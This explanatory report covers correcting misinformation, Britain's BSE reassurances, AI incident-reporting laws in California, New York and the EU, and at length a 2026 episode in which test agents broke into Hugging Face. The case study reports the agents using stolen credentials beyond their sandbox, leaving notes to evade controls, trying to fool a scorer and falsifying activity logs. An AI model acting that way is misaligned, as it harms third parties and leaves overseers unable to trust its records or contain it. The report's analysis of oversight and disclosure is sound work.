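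In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used a version of the warehouse story and found that people relied much less on the flammable liquids when the correction also gave evidence of another cause, arson. A retraction alone leaves the event unexplained, so people fall back on the explanation that was just withdrawn.

The software company should disclose the deletion early but not name a cause until it has evidence for one. Suppose it blames hackers on Monday because the deletion looked like an attack. If it announces on Wednesday that there were no hackers, but can't yet say what did happen, many patients will go on believing that a criminal has their records. If the company must correct itself, as OpenAI did over its account of the Hugging Face break-in, it should give the new explanation along with the retraction. When it doesn't have one yet, it can at least say which possibilities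 it has ruled out and how.

Staying silent about the cause is also risky, because other people will offer their own explanations. A security blogger may blame hackers on Monday afternoon whatever the company says, and patients will then hear his explanation first. Even before it can explain the incident, the company can reduce this risk by describing what it has observed, so that people have more than a rumour to go on. It can say that the agent logged in with its usual account and deleted the bookings over six hours, and that the engineers have so far found no sign of an outside login.

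Frightening errors may last longer than comforting ones. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports an experiment in which corrections removed the effect of positive misinformation but not of negative misinformation. The corrections reduced both effects equally, but the negative misinformation had more influence to begin with, so some remained. The experiment measured people's attitudes after a correction, not whether they would believe the same speaker again, so it doesn't show that a company unsure of the facts should err towards reassurance.

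### BSE: ten years of reassurance

Most of these experiments can't show what happens to trust over time. All 1,573 people who judged Brian and the doctor were students, Choi's company was fictitious, and Alriyami's study used real companies but made up their crises. Participants generally read one text and answered immediately. None of them had lost an appointment or had to decide whether to believe a fifth statement after four wrong ones. Britain's experience with BSE covers a much longer period, but a single case can't separate the effect of what officials told people from the effect of everything else that happened.

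British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Scientists hoped that it would behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that doesn't infect people. In 1989, an expert group led by zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Officials quoted the judgement for years, often without the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people and was causing a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is also fatal. The new form had killed 86 people in Britain by February 2001, the then agriculture minister told the House of Commons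 (Hansard, 2001).

The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (October 2000), the report of a public inquiry under the judge Nicholas Phillips, did not accuse the government of hiding the science. As researchers learned more, the reasons to doubt the comparison with scrapie became public. But officials never told people that the disease now seemed more likely to infect humans, and they kept saying that beef was safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry found that ministers and civil servants had wanted to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports, and that their "campaign of reassurances" was a mistake, but that they had not deliberately lied.

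"Beef is safe" also left out part of what officials knew. From 1989, slaughterhouses had to remove the brain, spinal cord and other parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, and beef was thought safe only if they did. Many statements omitted this condition, which misled slaughterhouse staff as well as shoppers. Workers who thought there was no danger had little reason to be careful about removing every piece of spinal cord, so the reassurance may have weakened the precaution it depended on. Inspectors later found that some pieces had not been removed.

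The same could happen in the hospitals. Suppose nurses are checking every clinic list by hand, and the software company announces on that basis that "patient safety is not affected." A tired nurse who hears only that may stop checking. The company could instead say, "Patients are safe as long as staff keep checking the lists by hand." This is less comforting, but she would know that the checks still matter.

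Once the government admitted the link, people felt betrayed, and the inquiry concluded that they had lost confidence in official statements about risk as well as in beef. The COVID-19 experiment couldn't measure this loss of confidence. A correction can remove a comforting belief but leave people less willing to trust its source. The new Food Standards Agency responded to the report with a promise, quoted by Just Food: "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so." To keep such a promise, an organisation has to announce when its opinion changes, including when it doesn't yet have proof. The software company would have to tell hospitals on Wednesday that it now thinks some cancer referrals may be among the deleted bookings, even if it can't confirm that until Friday.

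## Who must report an AI incident, and what does the public get to see?

The main rules on AI incidents in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report incidents to an authority, which usually keeps the reports confidential. None requires developers to tell the public. Most cover only incidents that have already done serious harm, so a company that causes a near miss can keep it private.

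### The rules in December 2026

California's law is the only one of the American state laws described here that is known to apply already. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines narrowly:

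- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
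- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit some of the categories to actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

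| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest | Legal duty since August 2025, EU enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Who reports** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" |
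| **Trigger** | The four kinds of incident above | Much the same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure |
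| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **What the public sees** | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual report by the office | No publication required | No publication of incident reports required |

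New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law and gave the Department of Financial Services power to write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For incidents, the main difference from California's law is New York's 72-hour deadline. Illinois has since passed a law with the same deadline, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The 72 hours can therefore start before the company has established what happened, which can take weeks. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the clock started.

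These state rules may not last. A bill in Congress called FRONTIER would override state laws on incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The essay objects that if a court struck down the bill's own transparency duties, the ban on state rules would remain in force, leaving no state or federal duty to report.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid. When the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025, it expected the article to apply from August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has marked up against the original text, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Article 73 depends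 on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unlikely to produce many reports until they apply.

The most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under a separate part of the act. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines for doing so. It also asks for an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it must still report serious incidents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that they comply.

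### A near miss that nobody has to report

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent on a programming task. The agent comes across a public file containing a working password for a hospital's network and starts to log in. An engineer notices and stops it.

SB 53 doesn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The RAISE Act wouldn't require one in January either. Article 73 wouldn't apply even if it were fully in force, since a programming agent under test is not a high-risk system and the event led to no harm. The code's deadlines wouldn't apply because there was no breach. Under all four sets of rules, the developer could fix its test without telling anyone and leave the hospital's password in the public file.

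If the agent had logged in and copied patient records, the code's five-day deadline would probably apply, and data-protection law might require notifying a regulator and the patients. California's AI law would still not require a report unless someone was injured or the damage was catastrophic.

A smaller change could matter more in California. If the agent had deleted lines from its activity log so that the engineer wouldn't see the login, the deception clause might apply even though the hospital had suffered no harm. The developer would then have to decide whether the deletion showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable engineers could disagree about that, and the developer would be deciding whether it had to file a report.

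### From the authority to the public

If a California developer discovers a reportable incident on 2 January 2027, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) by 17 January. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the company was using the model internally. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist has no right to see it. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

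The first official account the law guarantees is the annual summary to the Legislature and the governor. If the office sends its first summary at the start of January 2027, this incident wouldn't appear until the next one, a year later. That summary would combine it with other incidents and leave out the company's name, so a customer couldn't use it to find out whether her data had been involved.

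The public can file reports too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for both developers and the public. An engineer at a damaged company can use it to tell the state about an incident the developer hasn't reported. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review the public's.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In principle, this penalises some false reassurance. But the rule wouldn't cover a misleading statement about a stolen customer database, which is serious but not a catastrophic risk, and it doesn't require a company to say anything.

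### What the authorities did about the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in was an early test of SB 53, and the state said the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI had by then disclosed the break-in itself, but neither statement settles whether it also filed a report under the law.

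Snow's conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four categories, since there were no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The deception clause is harder to dismiss, because an independent investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research later found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The agents were taking a hacking test, but SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and a hacking test is not obviously one of those. The state could still argue that the faked logs did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow had testified, so he could not have considered them.

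At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Confidentiality makes her complaint hard to answer. If Cal OES has received no reports, it might be because no incident has qualified or because companies are ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after critics called the risks behind it science fiction. Wiener was running for Congress when he made that claim about SB 1047, and no one can test how officials would have applied a law that never took effect. But OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, also came to want stronger rules, and in August it asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards"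 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The EU's rules might have required a report, depending on which part applied. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, goes through the act's definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public pointed to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any. On this reading, one of the best-known AI incidents so far did not meet the act's definition of a serious incident.

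LawAI adds that the Commission has recognised that the definition, which was written for AI systems, fits general-purpose models badly. The Commission's guidelines and the code therefore treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. OpenAI has signed the code, so the five-day deadline could have applied, although lawyers might dispute whether the duty covers models still being tested internally. A report would have gone to the AI Office in confidence, so it would not have informed the public.

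California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead used his general powers to subpoena OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported, and to sue the company on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

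The public learned of the 80 alleged incidents from a lawsuit. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and "lost control" could describe anything from a break-in to an agent that briefly opened the wrong website. Still, the figure shows how little the reporting law might capture. If none of the incidents injured anyone, the loss-of-control clause did not require any of them to be reported.

### Databases built from the news

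Several organisations try to keep a public record of AI incidents without waiting for governments. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone. Most submissions are links to news stories, which editors check and group so that twenty articles about one crash count as one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify news reports from around the world. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a list of 29 items to record about an incident, such as who was harmed and how severely. If regulators adopted it, they could compare a case in Texas with one in Poland. The European Commission has said it wants its reporting rules to be compatible with both the monitor and the framework.

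Because these databases rely on the press, they record the incidents that journalists notice. A driverless car crash has witnesses and photographs, but a woman whose benefits claim was wrongly rejected may never learn that software made the decision, so no one calls a reporter. Famous companies get more coverage than obscure ones, and English-language journalists get more readers. A near miss inside a laboratory usually leaves no public trace. An editor could add Bonta's figure to a database as a single entry, but couldn't create 80 separate entries without dates and descriptions.

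The skew also affects trends. After a famous incident, more reporters look for similar ones, so the number of entries can rise even if the number of incidents doesn't. A headline that "AI incidents have doubled" may therefore cause undue alarm, while unrecorded near misses cause false reassurance. The databases are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but their entry counts are a poor estimate of how often it does.

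Mandatory reports would fill some of these gaps, though they would have their own skew because they record only incidents that meet a legal threshold. Outsiders would get the best picture by comparing the two kinds of record, but they can't do that while one is secret.

### The case for secrecy, and aviation's answer

There are good reasons to keep some reports confidential. The California Legislature justified the exemption in SB 53 by saying that reports might contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For instance, a report might describe a flaw that other companies haven't fixed yet. An engineer will also write more frankly about a mistake if she doesn't expect to read her words in a newspaper or hear them in court, and her company's lawyers, who have more reason to worry after Bonta's lawsuit, will let her.

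Secrecy also makes it harder for people to check the regulator. When Cal OES announced that the break-in fell below the threshold, people could question that conclusion because OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in. A report by the outside investigators OpenAI let in later gave them more evidence. Other developers also need the details to avoid the same mistake. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California must ensure the government itself gets enough information about serious incidents. Meeting that modest demand would still leave the public waiting for the annual summary.

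*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that led to SB 53, points to aviation as a model. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

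The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, then publish many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

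Aviation keeps the reporter's identity secret but publishes the lesson, whereas SB 53 keeps both secret, apart from what appears in an anonymised total. Aviation treats crashes differently from near misses. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, publishes its findings and names the airline.

Even in aviation, officials have stretched confidentiality beyond its purpose. In 2007 NASA refused to give the Associated Press the results of a large survey in which airline pilots described safety problems, partly because the results might damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. The pilots had been promised anonymity, which justified editing the data but not withholding it to protect the airlines' revenue. After an outcry, NASA's head said he regretted the impression that the agency put commercial interests ahead of safety, and NASA released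 an edited version.

NASA's system would be difficult to copy for AI because its reports come from individuals. A pilot who admits to misreading a chart is in a different position from a company that chose to run a dangerous test without enough safeguards, and giving the company immunity could reward carelessness. A closer equivalent would let engineers at AI companies report near misses to a neutral body. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who disclose a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but an engineer who stopped an agent from logging in to a hospital's systems might not have seen either.

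Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flights take off every day, so a report of a missed altitude could come from almost any crew. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a report that hundreds of agents broke into a model-hosting firm would identify OpenAI without naming it. When an incident damages outsiders, a regulator could do better by naming the company and withholding only the details that would help an attacker, until others have fixed the flaw. SB 53 already takes a similar approach to the safety documents developers must publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they generally have to describe the kind of information they removed and why.

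## How was the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face disclosed and understood?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents taking the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The agents copied credentials and some private data. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI realised a week later that they were its own.

The public learned this in pieces over six weeks. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

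| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal system. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. | An AI agent of unknown origin did it. |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible. | Nothing new |
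| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement. | OpenAI's models did it during a test, looking for the answers. |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds two updates. | The agents also used accounts on four other services, and outsiders will review their behaviour. |
| 5 August | Two OpenAI employees speak at Black Hat, a security conference. | Agents had exchanged messages for months and had caused an outage inside OpenAI days before the attack. |
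| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. | OpenAI's staff had seen signs since May. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. | The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. |

### Hugging Face goes first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good example of speaking early without guessing. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but that it didn't know which model powered the system. It described what the intruder had reached, said it was still checking whether that included customers' data, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Because the company hadn't named a culprit, it had nothing to retract when OpenAI came forward five days later.

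Journalists reasonably assumed that a person was behind the agents. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described an attacker who had automated a crime.

Some of Hugging Face's users compared the break-in to the Terminator films. "Literally the plot of terminator 2," one commented under the post, and another replied that it was more like the third film. The first commenter then congratulated the company on fixing the problem and discussed its choice of software. Others asked how a smaller firm could defend itself. A few comments from a technical audience can't represent the public, but these people used the film as shorthand, much as Kitzinger's focus groups did, and still took in the facts.

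### A calm headline on an alarming statement

The headline of OpenAI's 21 July statement, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", presents the two companies as partners, with no mention of an attacker or a victim. In the text below, OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and admitted that its models had used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers.

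Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, contrasted the announcement's "innocuous title" with the "bombshell news" underneath. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru thought the announcement was clever marketing that underplayed the matter (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The security expert Marcus Hutchins told the news site Straight Arrow that it was a public relations announcement first and an admission of fault second (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

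They were right about the headline, but it probably reassured few people, because news organisations wrote their own. CNBC reported that the models "broke out", and ABC7 reported that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that journalists on deadline tend to repeat a company's framing. In this case they repeated what the company said about powerful models but left out the partnership.

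OpenAI also did several things well. It published its findings a day after discovering that its agents were connected to the attack, although California officials later said that the state's AI law did not require a report. It called the findings preliminary, admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own.

Information that came out later showed that two passages in OpenAI's account made its control of its agents sound better than it was. OpenAI wrote that it ran such tests in a "highly isolated environment", but on 5 July its own staff had found that agents had gained administrator-level control of part of that environment. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but OpenAI gave no date, so readers couldn't tell that the alert came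 six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes three camps that drew very different conclusions from the same statement. Admirers of the technology, including Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, were amazed by what the models could do. Campaigners who fear that AI could destroy humanity thought the incident confirmed their warnings, and Andrea Miotti of the group ControlAI renewed his call for a ban on superintelligent AI. Many security specialists saw an ordinary failure, and Dan Guido called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

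All three camps could find support for their views in OpenAI's disclosure. It described in some detail what the models could do and admitted to the reduced safeguards, but did not say who had been watching the test. Within days, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick, a law professor, objected that a kill switch addresses the problem of an overly powerful machine, when the evidence pointed to a careless company. The August report strengthened her case by showing that OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, but its staff advised that it didn't need to.

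### More services, and messages nobody had mentioned

Over the next week OpenAI said little. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day a spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). Delangue had contributed a grateful quotation to the 21 July statement, but by 25 July he was asking OpenAI for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*).

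On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. One corrected an overly alarming impression left by the first version, which had mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". That sounded like a product about to go on sale, but OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since locked away.

OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It didn't name the services, but one company, Modal, confirmed that an agent had accessed its systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face amended its own technical account the next day to make clear that the agent had entered through a program a Modal customer had left unprotected, and that Modal's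 infrastructure was intact.

OpenAI also wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, which had compromised a whole platform. That is hard to reconcile with its later report, according to which agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI on 19 July, and staff were closing the route the agents had used by the early hours of 20 July. The statement is defensible if OpenAI meant only other companies' systems, but it didn't say so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a more useful answer on 29 July. When reporters asked whether the agents might have hacked more systems, he said, "There could be, yeah."

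The largest omission in July was that the agents had communicated with each other. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 folders in an internal software store that the agents had been using as a message board. Neither the statement nor its updates mentioned this. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* points out that Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July described a single agent.

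The public first heard about the messages from anonymous sources. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself", with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack. In most of the messages OpenAI later described, agents asked other agents for files, passwords and help with their tasks, which is strange but less like planning an escape. OpenAI may have needed more time to work out what the messages meant, but it could still have announced in July that it had found them.

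It finally did so on 5 August at Black Hat, where two employees also explained that agents had compromised an internal OpenAI system and caused an outage there a few days before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison used the talk to build a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). His favourite detail was how OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had taken, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so in response to the attack.

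A talk to security professionals suited the people who needed technical detail. Everyone else heard about it through the press. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) called the details "chilling". *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that many people also praised OpenAI for its candour. Delangue was less impressed, telling Forlini that he didn't know why any leading AI company wouldn't constantly check its agents' records, which he considered basic practice.

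Officials also relied on news reports. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states cited a Reuters story about how long OpenAI had failed to notice the attack. OpenAI had not yet published the relevant dates itself.

### What the agents were after

On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test, and that "all evidence" pointed to a narrow focus on solving it. Newspapers compared this to a student stealing the answer sheet.

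The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their main message board. The test asks an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by using a particular weakness in a program. Many agents had tasks where this was impossible. They could produce the flag by other means, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer. Their effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check.

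The first account is like a student stealing the answers to an exam, while in the second she already has the answers and breaks into the examiner's office to learn how to make her cheating look honest. The second is more worrying for anyone who later has to rely on an agent's records. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale.

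OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post that accompanied the technical report, still described looking up solutions as "a primary driver", but also explained that most agents already had the flag and carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI didn't tell readers that the second explanation changed the July account. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI knew better in July, and the investigators needed three visits to reach their conclusions. But OpenAI had been investigating its own role for only about a day when it wrote "all evidence". By late August the answer-sheet version had been circulating for five weeks, and research on corrections gives little reason to expect that one paragraph in a long post would replace it.

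The number of agents was also easy to misread as a measure of the damage. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than people had believed, because 700 agents had taken part and not one or two. Those agents all ran on a few models. The technical report has better figures for the damage, which show that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some users' private data, a little of it to places where anyone could see it.

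OpenAI said the activity had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data". That is true, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that no company's customers lost data.

### What was still missing in August

The most important new fact on 26 August was that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. In late May, one team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led other staff to the same kind of activity, and they let the test continue. OpenAI said the people who handled the next incident, in early July, didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

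OpenAI was franker about the early signals in its post than in its technical report. It wrote in the post that some of them "should have" led to an earlier response, and in the report that they "could have". However, the post's timeline omits the 27 June decision, and far more people will have read the post than the 37-page report.

OpenAI didn't explain who made that decision or why. It wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. It also referred to one of the affected services only as "Organization 1". Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the exact instructions researchers gave the agents, and that OpenAI did not answer her question about them. The researchers told the models to hack as part of the test, so without the exact wording, outsiders can't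 judge how clearly they told the models where to stop.

### How independent was the outside review?

The METR and Redwood review is the best public evidence on the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, then invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

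The researchers disclosed the limits of their work. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the terms of the review. The researchers wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their editing. The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, did much of the analysis.

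These restrictions don't make the finding about motive doubtful, since it goes against what OpenAI had said in July. They matter more for two questions the researchers couldn't assess: why staff let the test go on after 27 June, and whether OpenAI's new safeguards will work. OpenAI also claims that its models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That figure is reassuring, but the researchers didn't check it, and only OpenAI has vouched for it.

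According to The Decoder, METR has said that in a full investigation, investigators would trace the behaviour back to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes address them, which could take months. METR also accepts that a narrower review can give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did that well. But the reviewers, unlike air crash investigators, needed permission from the company under review to publish their findings.

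Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal opinion separately in Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident "a major warning shot". OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot" in its post. Cotra and OpenAI agreed about the danger, but her review didn't cover whether OpenAI had responded to it properly.

### Was the alarm an advertisement?

Some critics suspected that OpenAI was happy to frighten people. In *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) accused the company of using scare tactics to manipulate public opinion. He cited John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who sees a pattern going back to 2019. That year OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, calling it too dangerous to release, and Microsoft later invested $1 billion in the company.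 Thickstun argues that when a company proclaims the danger of its AI, investors take this as a sign of how powerful the AI is.

The order of events in 2019 doesn't show that the warning brought in the money. But the suspicion is understandable, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026.

The record contradicts the strongest form of the claim, that the incident was a publicity stunt. Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI faced subpoenas and a lawsuit over the attack, and Forlini estimated that the computing power for the investigation was worth $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the stunt theory ridiculous for similar reasons.

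Klonick makes the more careful claim that OpenAI's apology was also an advertisement, though she doesn't think the company staged anything. The text of 21 July supports her claim. In it, OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", announced that Hugging Face had joined a programme that gives security teams access to its hacking-capable models, and encouraged other defenders to apply.

OpenAI's first statement left out some of the most frightening details, though, which suggests that its main aim was not to frighten people. It didn't mention the message board, the other services or the agents' takeover of a computing cluster inside OpenAI two days earlier. Gebru's complaint that OpenAI underplayed the matter is compatible with Klonick's that it advertised the product, because OpenAI drew attention to its models' abilities and away from its staff's failures.

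The journalist Eoin Higgins later made the most sweeping criticism, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). He argues that the press repeated "AI company ad copy", and lists commentators who wrote of "rogue" agents and "civilizations". He says the agents were following a logical path out of a badly restricted environment, not really cheating or hacking.

Higgins's account is falsely reassuring, though he is right that the restrictions were poor and that the METR review couldn't examine them. The agents used stolen credentials to run commands on another company's servers, which is hacking whether or not the route was logical. He also writes that the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed them to, but according to both August reports, OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. Some agents described the attack as unauthorised in their own reasoning, and a few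 declined to take part.

### Anthropic's espionage report

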